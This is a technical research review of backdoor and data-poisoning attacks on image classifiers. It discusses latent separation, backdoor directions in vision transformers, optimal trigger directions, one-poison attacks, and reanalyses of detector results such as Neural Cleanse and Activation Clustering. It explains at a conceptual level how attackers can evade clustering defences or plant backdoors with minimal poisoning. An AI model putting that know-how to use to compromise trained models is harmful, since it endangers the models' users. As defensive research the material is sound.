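Research on backdoors also uses the words "separable", "linear" and "orthogonal" for properties that neither score measures and that can be inconsistent with the scores. Latent separation means that poisoned and clean images form distinct clusters inside the network. A backdoor direction is a vector in the network's activations, and a trigger direction is a vector in the pixels.

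### Latent separation

Input detection methods such as Activation Clustering and SCAn rely on an assumption that Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, state precisely. Split the network into a feature extractor $f$, which covers everything before the last layer, and a final linear layer that turns features into labels. The vector $f(x)$ is the latent representation of image $x$. For each label $c$, collect the representations of all training images that carry it:

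$$H^c = \{\, f(x_i) : y_i = c \,\}.$$

The defender assumes that this set forms two clusters for the target label, one clean and one poisoned, and a single cluster for each other label. In the sticker example, the "airplane" set contains real airplanes and also frogs, trucks and cats with stickers. The defender discards the cluster that looks poisoned, without needing to know the trigger.

Qi and colleagues found that poisoned and clean images form separate clusters under a wide range of existing attacks on CIFAR-10. They suggest two reasons. The first is that the trigger's signal must be strong enough to outweigh the rest of the picture, and it appears only in poisoned images. The second is that the network learns a shortcut, such as "sticker means airplane", that uses none of the features of real airplanes, so it does not need to represent poisoned images and real airplanes alike.

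The shortcut explanation, like orthogonality, treats the backdoor and the clean task as almost unrelated. However, clustering compares poisoned images with clean images of the target class, while the orthogonality score compares them with clean images of all classes. Suppose a backdoor gives triggered frogs the same representation inside the network as airplanes, so that the two form a single cluster. Suppose also that the average gradients of the ten classes have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other. The gradient for airplanes, and so for triggered frogs, then makes an angle of 72° with the average over all ten classes, because the cosine is $1/\sqrt{10}$. This backdoor would count as orthogonal by the 70° convention but have no latent separation.

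Zhang and colleagues claim that linearity and latent separation go together, but they support this only with plots. The claim is plausible because strong activations could cause both. A strongly activated neuron stays in the linear part of ReLU and also moves the image's representation a long way. However, only separation depends on how far the trigger moves the representation compared with the normal spread of the target class. A neuron that is equally active on real airplanes and on triggered frogs can have an R² of 1.00 and contribute nothing to separation.

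Clusters can also be well separated when the linearity score is low. Suppose that 100 neurons vary independently across the images of a class, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the trigger raises each one by only 0.5 on average. The centres of the two clusters are then $0.5\times\sqrt{100}=5$ standard deviations apart, so the clusters are clearly separated even though every neuron may still be close to the bend in ReLU. SIG may be a real example, since its linearity score is only 0.77 but Activation Clustering and SCAn both find all of its poisoned images with very few false alarms. A proper test of the claim would require measuring the separation for each attack, for example as the distance between the clusters divided by their spread.

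### Attacks that leave no separate cluster

An attacker who controls training can penalise separation directly by adding a term to the loss. Qi and colleagues asked whether an attacker who controls only some of the data could also avoid separation. They found that the poisoned images from one earlier attack of this kind, whose trigger works on a single class, still formed a noticeable cluster when the network was trained with standard data augmentation (random changes to the images, such as flips). The attack had previously seemed to reduce separation.

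Their own attacks label the poisoned images differently. The attacker puts the trigger on images from all classes, then gives each one the target label with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise leaves its correct label. If he alters 1,000 images and $\eta$ is one half, about 500 get the label "airplane" and the rest keep labels such as "frog" and "truck". A neuron that forces "airplane" whenever it detects the trigger would misclassify the correctly labelled images. The network has to use the trigger together with the rest of the picture, so its representation of a poisoned image mixes the two.

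The correctly labelled images also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker uses weakened triggers in the training set and the full trigger at test time. The attacker can also put different parts of the trigger on different training images, so their representations scatter. Qi and colleagues report that these attacks got past existing defences based on latent separation on standard data sets, with a high ASR and very little loss of clean accuracy.

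Latent separation is therefore common but not necessary for a backdoor. The attacks are older than the two scores, so the paper doesn't report how they would score. Mixing the trigger with ordinary features might lower both scores, but the result would depend on whether the researcher used the weakened trigger or the full one. Clustering uses training images with weakened triggers, whereas an attack at test time uses the full trigger. The full trigger could push neuron activations far above zero and produce a high linearity score even in a model whose training images form no separate cluster.

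### Backdoor directions in vision transformers

A backdoor direction is a vector in activation space along which the trigger moves the representation. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) looked for such vectors in a different kind of network from those in the 2024 study. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. An extra token, [CLS], gathers information about the whole image, and the model predicts the label from it. Each layer computes an output from the tokens and adds it to them, and the running total is called the residual stream.

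The models came already trained from BackdoorBench. Their training data was CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, with 1%, 5% or 10% of it poisoned. The seven attacks were BadNets, TrojanNN, Blend, Input-aware, WaNet, SSBA (which adds faint noise computed for each image) and BPP (which rounds off the colours slightly), though not every attack was available for every data set.

The direction is easy to compute for anyone who knows the trigger. Take a set of clean images $x$, make a triggered copy $x_t$ of each, and run both through the model. If $x^l$ stands for the activations at layer $l$, the direction is the average difference:

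$$r^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \bigl(x_t^l - x^l\bigr).$$

Karayalçin and colleagues computed one version of the vector from the [CLS] token alone and another from all tokens together. Because any two sets of images have an average difference, finding a vector does not show that the backdoor depends on it. They tested for that dependence by changing the vector and observing the output.

In the first test, called steering, they added the vector to the activations of clean images and subtracted it from those of triggered images. Across 33 models with an initial ASR of at least 90%, adding the all-token vector at one layer changed the prediction to the target label for 93.7% of clean images. Subtracting it restored the correct label for 53.8% of triggered images. With the [CLS] vector, these figures were 67.6% and 21.3%. They did not tune the steering strength.

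In the second test, they edited the weights so that no layer could write along the direction. With $\hat r$ as the direction scaled to length 1, each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream becomes

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{T} W .$$

For example, let $\hat r$ be (0.6, 0.8) and suppose a layer originally added (2, 1) to the stream. The component along $\hat r$ has length 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is orthogonal to $\hat r$ in the literal sense that the two activation vectors are at right angles.

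| Data set | Models | ASR before / after | Clean accuracy before / after | Triggered images labelled correctly, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% / 0.3% | 95.4% / 93.9% | 2.3% / 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% / 15.9% | 78.6% / 78.0% | 2.6% / 51.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 8 | 99.0% / 1.3% | 70.7% / 70.4% | 0.8% / 56.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% / 6.7% | 82.8% / 82.0% | 2.1% / 64.7% |

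The edit brought the ASR below 5% for every attack except Blend on CIFAR-100, where it fell only from 99.5% to 53.9% in the model with 5% poisoning. The edit worked for patches, warps and noise that changes from image to image, so a trigger's pixels can differ between images and still have a common direction in the activations.

The small loss of clean accuracy can be misleading, though, because losing one of CIFAR-100's classes lowers overall accuracy by only about a point. The appendix also lists recall, apparently for the target class. In the CIFAR-100 model with a TrojanNN trigger and 5% poisoning, recall fell from 90% to 0%, so the edited model no longer recognised the target class. For WaNet, it fell from 75% to 14%. In these models, the vector may have represented the target class as well as the trigger. This cannot explain all the results, because losing a class on CIFAR-10 would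 lower accuracy by almost ten points, and the average loss there was 1.5.

How well the vector worked also depended on the layer. For fixed triggers such as BadNets, TrojanNN and Blend, steering with all tokens worked from the earliest layers, while the trigger was still a set of local patterns. The direction appeared in the [CLS] token later, usually with a sharp rise in ASR over two or three layers. This rise came earlier for WaNet, SSBA and BPP. Karayalçin and colleagues explain that these triggers make small changes all over the image, so the model can detect them in each token separately. BadNets and WaNet behaved similarly in two other transformer designs, DeiT-S and Swin-S.

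They also compared the directions with adversarial examples, images with tiny pixel changes computed to make a model err. In a CIFAR-100 model with a WaNet backdoor, changes that happened to send clean images to the target label moved the activations along the backdoor direction, with an average cosine of 0.72 at the seventh layer. For BadNets, the average was only 0.08. Changes of this size can imitate an invisible trigger but not a visible patch. When applied to triggered images, adversarial changes returned between 20% and 50% of them to their original class, and in the later layers the activations moved against the backdoor direction for all attacks.

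All of this requires the trigger, so Karayalçin and colleagues do not offer the edit as a defence. They also tried a check that needs only the weights. It looks for a label whose output weights align unusually well with the early layers. The check easily detected WaNet and BPP models, gave borderline results for SSBA, and failed on patch triggers.

### Why a backdoor direction does not fix the scores

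The orthogonality score compares gradients with respect to the weights, whereas a backdoor direction is a vector of activations. Suppose a clean image enters the last layer with activations (1, 0) and the trigger adds (0, 1), giving (1, 1). The backdoor direction is orthogonal to the clean activations, so deleting it removes the trigger without affecting the clean image. But if the error signals for the clean and triggered images point the same way, the angle between their gradients in that layer is only 45°, the same as the angle between their activations. This is close to the 43° of Composite, the least orthogonal attack in the 2024 study.

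Linearity measures how linearly a group of neurons responds to added noise, but a single direction can control a backdoor even if the neurons that produce it respond very nonlinearly. Published results suggest that the two properties may not go together. In the ResNet-18 models of Zhang and colleagues, Blend scored 1.00 for linearity and WaNet 0.82. In the transformers, removing one direction eliminated WaNet but left much of Blend on CIFAR-100. These results don't directly contradict each other because the networks and data sets differ. A direct test would require computing the scores and the directions on the same models.

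### Trigger directions and the spread of clean images

A trigger direction is the vector that the trigger adds to an image's pixels, so it exists before anyone trains a model. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024) studied which direction works best for a trigger of fixed length $s$ in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*. They assume two classes and an attacker who adds the same vector $\eta$ to a fixed share of the training data and gives those examples the target label. The attacker wants low error on both clean and triggered data but does not control the training.

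If each class follows a multivariate normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the data vary in each direction, the best trigger is

$$\eta^{*} = s\,u_p ,$$

where $u_p$ is the eigenvector of $\Sigma$ with the smallest eigenvalue. This is the direction in which clean data vary least. To see why, picture the clean data as a cloud of points ten units wide and one unit tall. A trigger that moves points three units sideways leaves them inside the cloud, among clean points with other labels. A trigger that moves them three units up puts them in empty space, where the model can give them any label without affecting clean data.

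The theorem also implies that, for normally distributed data, the squared length of the trigger must grow in proportion to $\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. If the clean data do not vary in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction succeeds. For example, if a corner pixel is black in every clean picture, changing it very slightly is enough. Success here means that, as $n$ grows without limit, the errors stay within a constant factor of a clean model's error. The proof also assumes that the learning method improves as quickly on poisoned data as on clean data. The theorem therefore can't be used to predict how well a faint trigger works on a particular network trained on 50,000 images.

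The experiments support the claim about length better than the claim about direction. When Wang, Xian and colleagues raised the brightness of a 3 × 3 patch on CIFAR-10 from 1 to 30 on a scale of 255, accuracy on triggered images rose from 51% to 99%. To test direction, they simulated two classes centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) and varied the trigger's angle. Vertical triggers worked best, as predicted. However, the vertical direction had the least variation and was also at right angles to the line between the classes, so the simulation does not show which property mattered. They also found that WaNet and two of Qi and colleagues' attacks change low-variance dimensions the most, while BadNets does not. BadNets still has an ASR close to 100% in most published tests, so a low-variance direction can help an attacker but is not essential.

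### One poisoned example

In high dimensions, an attacker can find a nearly unused direction without studying the data. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that a single poisoned example can then be enough. The attacker picks a random direction $u$ and adds one training example, $x_p = r u$, with the label he wants. At test time he adds a multiple of $x_p$ to any input. For a linear classifier with a standard loss (the regularised hinge loss), the backdoor works with high probability if

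$$r > \tfrac12\Bigl(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + 4/C}\Bigr).$$

Here $R$ is the length of the longest clean example, $C$ is a training setting that controls how much each example counts, and $\tau$ is an upper limit on the cosine between $x_p$ and any clean example. Together, the clean examples could pull the classifier away from $x_p$ by up to $n\tau R$, and $x_p$ has to be long enough to outweigh this pull. If no clean example has any component along $u$, then $\tau=0$ and the condition simplifies to $r > 1/\sqrt C$. In that case, Peinemann and colleagues also prove that the poisoned and clean linear models give identical outputs on clean data, because the poison changes only the weight along $u$, which clean inputs multiply by zero.

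The attacker does not need to see the training data, but he must know $R$, $n$, the model's design, its training settings and the range of its outputs. For networks, the proof covers wide ReLU networks that have no bias terms and whose weights stay close to their random starting values. The attacker also needs a limit on how fast the output changes around $x_p$.

For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images and 3,072 values per image, a 99% guarantee requires a poisoned example about 4,700 times as long as the longest clean image. But in Peinemann and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, which separated vehicles from animals, the attack always succeeded with a poisoned example no longer than the longest clean image. The test-time patch was about four times that length, which would take most pixels outside the range a real picture can have. They did not study whether a defender could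 spot the attack.

A trigger can use a direction that no clean image uses without scoring high on orthogonality, even in a linear model. Suppose no clean image uses the second pixel, one clean image is (3, 0), and the trigger adds (0, 1). In a linear model, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the image itself, so the gradients for the clean and triggered images are (3, 0) and (3, 1), which are 18° apart. If the two losses push the output in opposite directions, the angle between the loss gradients is 162°. Neither angle is close to 90°, although the trigger is at right angles to the clean image.

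### When a stronger training trigger weakens the attack

Wang, Xian and colleagues conclude that longer triggers make stronger attacks, but they assume that the trigger is the same in training and at test time. In practice, the test-time trigger may be limited, for example by the size of a sticker on a road sign, while the attacker can make the training trigger as strong as they like. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of varying the training strength $\alpha$ while keeping the test strength fixed.

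Flynn and colleagues' theory covers linear classifiers and similar models, with a penalty on large weights. The two classes are normally distributed around $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with the same covariance matrix, and the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of examples. The attacker takes some examples from one class, adds a multiple $\alpha$ of the trigger direction $v$ to them, and changes their labels. The theory also assumes that $v$ is nearly perpendicular to the class signal $\mu$, and remains so when $\mu$ is repeatedly multiplied by the covariance matrix. They justify this by noting that two random directions in high dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and that attackers don't usually design patches to resemble a class.

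For squared-error loss, the weight that the model learns along the trigger is approximately

$$h(\alpha) = \frac{a\,\alpha}{b + c\,\alpha^2},$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive and do not depend on $\alpha$. With all three equal to 1, the weight is 0.40 at $\alpha=0.5$, reaches a maximum of 0.50 at $\alpha=1$, and drops to 0.19 at $\alpha=5$. A very weak trigger leaves little trace on the model. A very strong one lets the model fit the poisoned examples with a small weight, because the trigger itself is so large. When the attacker then uses the weaker test-time trigger, that small weight is not enough to change the label. A weight of 5 and a training trigger of length 2 raise the output by 10, and so do a weight of 1 and a trigger of length 10. A test trigger of length 0.5 then raises the output by 2.5 in the first model but by only 0.5 in the second.

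Clean accuracy rises with the training strength, because poisoned examples that are easy to fit interfere less with the rest of the data. Flynn and colleagues also prove that, for squared-error loss, a trigger has the most influence along the direction of least variation, which agrees with the earlier theorem.

They checked these predictions on two CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes and automobiles, with 5% of the data poisoned. Logistic regression followed the theory closely. Results for a ResNet-18, averaged over 25 runs, also showed the rise in clean accuracy, the peak in ASR and the advantage of low-variance directions. The proofs do not cover deep networks or more than two classes. In the experiments that varied trigger strength, the ASR rose and fell while the trigger's direction stayed the same, so the angle between the trigger and the class signal cannot by itself predict an attack's success.

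The next table compares the two scores with the other three notions.

| Notion | Space | Measurement | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality score | Loss gradients, one entry per weight | Angle between the average gradients on clean and triggered images | Model, clean images, triggered images, target label |
| Linearity score | Inputs and outputs of the compromised sub-network | R² of a linear regression of output changes on input changes | Model, triggered images |
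| Latent separation | Activations before the last layer | Cluster analysis of training images with the same label | Model, poisoned training set |
| Backdoor direction | Activations at a chosen layer | Average difference between triggered and clean copies, tested by steering or editing weights | Model, clean images, trigger |
| Trigger direction | Pixels | Variation of clean images along the trigger, or its angle to the class signal | Clean images, trigger; no model |

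## Do the scores predict whether a backdoor is detected?

Zhang and colleagues propose three hypotheses about detection. All three concern linearity, not the angle between gradients:

- Trigger inversion is effective against linear backdoors but needs a lot of computation.
- Statistical defences, such as Activation Clustering and SPECTRE, are most effective when poisoned and clean images are clearly separated inside the network, which they expect in more linear models.
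- Weight analysis is effective against highly linear backdoors.

They also expect linearity to matter less for trigger inversion than for statistical defences. If so, trigger inversion should be the better choice against backdoors with low linearity.

The paper reports that the defences' results correlate with the scores, but it gives no correlation coefficient and relies on examples such as Reflection and Composite. Its tables are detailed enough for a fuller test. The counts and correlations below are based on the paper's published results and detection thresholds but do not appear in it. They cover the 13 attacks that have scores, which excludes the clean-label attack.

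### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion starts from clean images and changes their pixels step by step, each time in the direction that most raises the score for the suspected label. Zhang and colleagues argue that a more linear model makes the trigger easier to reconstruct. If the score rose in a straight line as the trigger appeared, every step would move the image toward the trigger.

However, the linearity score doesn't measure whether the search has a slope to follow from a clean picture. Suppose a neuron adds up how well nine pixels match a sticker, from 0 to 9, and outputs $\max(0, s-4)$, where $s$ is the total. Around a complete sticker ($s=9$) the response is a straight line, so R² is 1.00. On a clean picture with $s=2$, the output is zero and stays zero after a small change to the pixels, so the search has no slope to follow even though the backdoor is perfectly linear once the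 trigger is present. Whether linear backdoors are easier to find therefore has to be tested by experiment.

The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results, sorted by linearity. Numbers in bold are above the detection threshold.

| Attack | Linearity | Neural Cleanse (above 2.0) | Pixel (above 2.0) | ABS (above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanNN | 1.00 | **3.63** | **4.32** | **1.00** |
| Blend | 1.00 | **5.67** | **6.46** | **1.00** |
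| Invisible | 1.00 | **5.88** | **8.63** | 0.29 |
| Lira | 1.00 | **2.85** | **4.68** | 0.34 |
| BadNets | 0.99 | **7.77** | **5.72** | **1.00** |
| Dynamic | 0.99 | **3.74** | **5.89** | **1.00** |
| Input-aware | 0.99 | 1.56 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Reflection | 0.88 | 1.80 | 1.13 | 0.50 |
| Instagram | 0.82 | 1.33 | 1.39 | **0.94** |
| WaNet | 0.82 | 0.81 | 1.64 | 0.50 |
| DFST | 0.79 | 1.79 | **2.02** | 0.73 |
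| SIG | 0.77 | 0.97 | 1.45 | 0.34 |
| Composite | 0.68 | 1.61 | 0.91 | 0.34 |

No attack has a linearity score between 0.88 and 0.99, so the attacks form two groups. Neural Cleanse flags six of the seven attacks in the upper group and none of the six in the lower group. Pixel flags six in the upper group and one in the lower group, DFST, whose index is barely above the threshold. ABS flags four in the upper group and one in the lower group.

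The result for Neural Cleanse is strong. If it had flagged six of the 13 attacks at random, the chance of such a clean split would be 7 in 1,716, or 0.4%. That figure is somewhat too low because the attacks are not independent; Instagram and DFST, for example, are both filters.

The rank correlation between linearity and the detection index is 0.71 for Neural Cleanse, 0.66 for Pixel and 0.22 for ABS. Almost all of the 0.71 comes from the gap between the two groups. The correlation is zero within the upper group and 0.2 within the lower group. Linearity can therefore help predict whether Neural Cleanse flags a model, but not how high the index will be.

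The angle between gradients predicts detection nearly as well as linearity does. Neural Cleanse flags five of the seven attacks above 70° and one of the six below, and the rank correlation is 0.56. The two scores' predictions differ for only two attacks, Invisible and SIG. Invisible is at 69.96°, so rounding the angle to a whole degree would remove that difference. SIG is therefore the main evidence for preferring linearity, since it has a large angle but low linearity and Neural Cleanse does not flag it.

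A rule based on the type of trigger also predicts detection fairly well. Instagram, DFST, WaNet and Composite restyle the picture, warp it or combine ordinary features, and Neural Cleanse misses all four. The other nine attacks paste, blend or add a pattern, and Neural Cleanse flags six of them. Linearity improves on this rule for only two attacks, Reflection and SIG.

ABS gives Invisible and Lira lower indices than the clean model's 0.38, although both attacks have a linearity score of 1.00. This is probably because ABS stimulates one neuron at a time. If a backdoor depends on several neurons, each may respond linearly without being able to force the label alone.

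### Input-aware: high linearity, no detection

Input-aware is the clearest exception. Its linearity of 0.99 and angle of 70.72° both predict detection, but all three detectors miss it. Pixel gives it an index of 0.82, well below the clean model's 1.41.

The attack generates a different trigger for each image, whereas Neural Cleanse and Pixel search for one pattern that works on all images. This can't be the full explanation, since Invisible and Lira also compute their noise separately for each image, and both methods detect those attacks. Perhaps the noise in each of those attacks is similar enough across images for a single pattern to imitate it, but nobody has tested this on these models.

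The linearity score measures how the chosen neurons respond once a trigger has activated them, so it would be just as high whether one pattern or a thousand could activate them. A detector has to find such a pattern, so its success also depends on which patterns its search can produce. FeatureRE can imitate a wider range of image changes than ABS, and it did far better against the Input-aware attack in the FeatureRE paper's own test.

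### Input detection

Linearity is much worse at predicting the results of the four methods that look for poisoned images in the training set. The next table gives the share of poisoned images that each method found on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Linearity | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | SPECTRE | SCAn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanNN | 1.00 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Blend | 1.00 | 100% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
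| Invisible | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Lira | 1.00 | 98% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| BadNets | 0.99 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dynamic | 0.99 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Input-aware | 0.99 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Reflection | 0.88 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Instagram | 0.82 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| WaNet | 0.82 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| DFST | 0.79 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SIG | 0.77 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
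| Composite | 0.68 | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% |

Activation Clustering finds every poisoned image for four of the six attacks with low linearity, but none for Dynamic, which has a linearity of 0.99. Spectral Signatures finds none for TrojanNN and Lira, which both have a linearity of 1.00. On average, it finds 63% of the poisoned images for attacks with high linearity and 60% for those with low linearity. SPECTRE finds 80% of Composite's poisoned images and discards 6.6% of the clean ones, although Zhang and colleagues write that Composite resists all the defences.

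To compare all seven methods, suppose we predict that a method succeeds when linearity is at least 0.99 and fails otherwise. A method succeeds if it flags the model or finds more than half of the poisoned images. The last column shows how often we would be right if we ignored linearity and always predicted the more common outcome for that method.

| Method | Successes, high linearity | Successes, low linearity | Correct using linearity | Correct using one fixed prediction |
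|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 6 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Pixel | 6 of 7 | 1 of 6 | 11 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| ABS | 4 of 7 | 1 of 6 | 9 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| Activation Clustering | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 8 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Spectral Signatures | 5 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 7 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| SPECTRE | 7 of 7 | 5 of 6 | 8 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| SCAn | 3 of 7 | 1 of 6 | 8 of 13 | 9 of 13 |

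Linearity helps predict whether Neural Cleanse and Pixel will detect a backdoor, but makes little difference for ABS. For all four input detection methods, it does worse than the fixed prediction. This is the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues expected. Trigger inversion is not better at detecting low-linearity attacks either. Against the six low-linearity attacks, the three model detectors succeed in 2 of 18 cases and the four input detectors in 14 of 24. However, the two tasks differ in difficulty because the input detectors have access to the poisoned training set.

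Their hypothesis about statistical defences could still be right as worded, because it is about separation inside the network. The results undermine only the inference from linearity to separation.

Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE give different results on TrojanNN and Lira, which suggests that the choice of method matters more here than the backdoor. Spectral Signatures searches for poisoned images along the direction in which the activations vary most. Suppose one image in 200 is poisoned, ordinary variation has a variance of 1 in every direction, and the trigger moves an image by 5 standard deviations. The poisoned images add only about 0.005 × 25 = 0.12 to the variance along the trigger's direction. If clean images vary even slightly more in some other direction, Spectral Signatures will use that direction instead and miss the poisoned images. SPECTRE first corrects for the normal spread,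 so a few images far from the rest stand out. With one image in 20 poisoned, the added variance would be about 1.2, and both methods could succeed. The linearity score does not depend on how many poisoned images the training set contains.

The tests of Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE also appear to be very small. Their detection rates in the table are all multiples of 20%, and the false positive rate rises by 0.1 points each time the detection rate drops by 20 points. This pattern fits a test with 5 poisoned and 1,000 clean images in which the method always discards 70 images. The paper does not state how many images it used, but if this is right, the 80% for Composite is four poisoned images out of five. Activation Clustering's 98% for Lira requires at least 45 poisoned images, so that test was larger.

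The two attacks with the smallest angles, Composite and Reflection, are also the hardest for these methods to detect overall. But Instagram's angle is only 1.4° larger than Reflection's, and three of the four methods find all of its poisoned images. The angle can vary by much more than 1.4° between training runs, so this pattern may be a coincidence.

### Weight analysis

For weight analysis, Zhang and colleagues used the method that won a 2022 backdoor detection competition. They applied it to their 30 poisoned and 30 clean ResNet-18 networks for each attack. In each of five rounds, they fitted the method's classifier to four fifths of the networks and tested it on the rest.

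| Attack | AUC | Poisoned networks found | Linearity | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1.00 | 100% | 0.99 | 78.79° |
| Blend | 0.84 | 80% | 1.00 | 72.63° |
| WaNet | 0.62 | 57% | 0.82 | 65.44° |

The results are weak evidence for their conclusion that weight analysis works well against highly linear backdoors. The attack with the lowest linearity has the lowest AUC, but the patch and Blend attacks have almost the same linearity and very different AUCs. The angle puts all three attacks in the right order, but this is also weak evidence, because a random ranking of three attacks would be right one time in six.

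Patch, Blend and WaNet also differ in how much of the image they change and whether they set pixels to fixed values, so these three attacks cannot show which property affects detection. Attacks on which the two scores disagree would be more informative. For example, SIG and Blend have almost the same angle but linearity scores of 0.77 and 1.00, so a large gap in detection AUC between them would support linearity as a predictor of detection.

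The linearity scores in the comparison are the same as those in the main table, so they apparently describe one earlier model per attack, not the 90 poisoned networks. Also, with 30 networks of each kind, guessing could easily give an AUC anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.65, so the WaNet result may be no better than chance.

Which attacks are easier to detect also depends on the method. The weight check that Karayalçin and colleagues tried on vision transformers gave the opposite result, detecting WaNet but not patch triggers.

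### The same attacks on traffic signs

Zhang and colleagues also ran the detectors on the GTSRB traffic signs. The comparison below uses the linearity scores from CIFAR-10, since most attacks have none for GTSRB. Neural Cleanse flags six of the seven attacks with high linearity, as before, but now also flags three of the six with low linearity. The rank correlation between its index and linearity drops from 0.71 to 0.29. Pixel flags five attacks with high linearity and two with low linearity, and ABS flags five with high linearity and one with low linearity.

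For five of the 13 attacks, Neural Cleanse reaches a different verdict on the two data sets:

| Attack | Linearity on CIFAR-10 | Index on CIFAR-10 | Index on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 1.00 | 5.67 | 1.13 |
| Input-aware | 0.99 | 1.56 | 4.04 |
| Reflection | 0.88 | 1.80 | 2.56 |
| Instagram | 0.82 | 1.33 | 2.16 |
| Composite | 0.68 | 1.61 | 2.61 |

Blend, which was one of the easiest attacks to detect, now has the lowest index of all. Input-aware, which all three detectors miss on CIFAR-10, is now above the threshold for all three. Reflection and Composite, the main examples of backdoors that resist detection, are both above Neural Cleanse's threshold.

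These changes show that a score measured on one data set is an unreliable guide to another. Even Neural Cleanse's CIFAR-10 index has a rank correlation of only 0.48 with its GTSRB index. The changes do not disprove the hypothesis, because the linearity scores may also have changed. Blend might be much less linear on GTSRB, for example.

Some of the GTSRB flags may also be false alarms. The clean model has an index of 1.88, just below the threshold, and Instagram's 2.16 is not much higher. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether the label that stood out was the attacker's.

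The input detection results are also mixed. Activation Clustering again finds none of the poisoned images for Dynamic, Reflection and Composite, and now misses SIG and Input-aware as well. Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE find at least two thirds of the poisoned images for every attack, but they also discard about 30% of the clean images. SCAn finds 93% of the poisoned images for Reflection without discarding any clean ones, but for Input-aware it finds no poisoned images and discards 93% of the clean ones.

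### Class subspace orthogonalization

The detectors in the 2024 study date from 2019 to 2022. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) modifies several detectors to make them more sensitive. The method is based on the idea that a label can look suspicious because of its ordinary features. If frogs are very easy to recognise, a detector may find that it takes little to make the network output "frog", and the real target label no longer stands out.

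They explain the idea with a linear classifier that has three features (blue sky, green skin and the sticker). The weights are (2, 0, 1.5) for "airplane" and (0, 2.6, 0) for "frog". A simple detector searches for the input of length 1 that gives each label its highest score. That score equals the length of the weight vector, which is 2.5 for "airplane" and 2.6 for "frog", so the backdoored label does not stand out. If the input must also be at right angles to the clean images of the label under test, the search for "frog" can't use green skin and its best score drops to 0. The search for "airplane" can't use blue sky but can still use the sticker, so its best score is 1.5.

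Such a strict requirement would not work with a lot of real data. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and 3,072 values per image, so the clean images of one class could easily cover every direction and leave no room for the trigger. Yang and colleagues therefore use a softer version inside the network, with ten clean images per class:

1. For each label $t$, learn a mask $v_t$ over the activations of the last convolutional layer. The masked activations should be enough to recognise the class, and the remaining ones should not.
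2. Run the detector as usual, but add a penalty when the activations of the candidate input resemble the masked activations of clean images from class $t$.

With $S(z)$ for the activations of a candidate input $z$, and $D_t$ for the clean images of class $t$, the penalty is

$$C_t(z)=\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t}\max\Bigl(0,\ \cos\bigl(S(z),\,v_t\odot S(x)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

"Orthogonalization" here refers to activation vectors, not to gradients. The method is also compatible with many detectors. The most successful combination uses MMBD, a 2024 detector that searches for an input with the largest possible margin, meaning the gap between the score for one label and the highest score among the rest. The combined method minimises

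$$-\Bigl[g_t(z)-\max_{k\neq t} g_k(z)\Bigr]+\lambda\,C_t(z),$$

where $g_k(z)$ is the score for label $k$ and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. It flags the model if one label's margin is an outlier. Unlike Neural Cleanse, MMBD makes no assumption about the trigger's size or shape.

For each attack, Yang and colleagues trained ten backdoored models and ran each detector five times on every model. A detection counted only if the detector also identified the target label. They kept the share of poisoned images close to the minimum that still gave a high ASR, which makes detection harder. BadNets, for example, had an ASR of 99.9% on CIFAR-10 with 0.1% of the training set poisoned.

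WaNet and Input-aware are the most useful attacks for testing whether linearity predicts detection. Their linearity scores in the 2024 study were 0.82 and 0.99, and here both had 5% of the training set poisoned and used the same network design. If linearity made backdoors easier to detect, detectors should find Input-aware more often than WaNet. The next table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, where "CSO" means the added penalty.

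| Data set | Models | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse + CSO | MMBD | MMBD + CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 26 | 54 | 90 | 88 |
| CIFAR-10 | Input-aware | 44 | 74 | 76 | 84 |
| CIFAR-10 | clean | 72 | 70 | 86 | 96 |
| GTSRB | WaNet | 72 | 78 | 88 | 100 |
| GTSRB | Input-aware | 10 | 10 | 24 | 36 |
| GTSRB | clean | 62 | 74 | 76 | 86 |
| TinyImageNet, 40 classes | WaNet | 38 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
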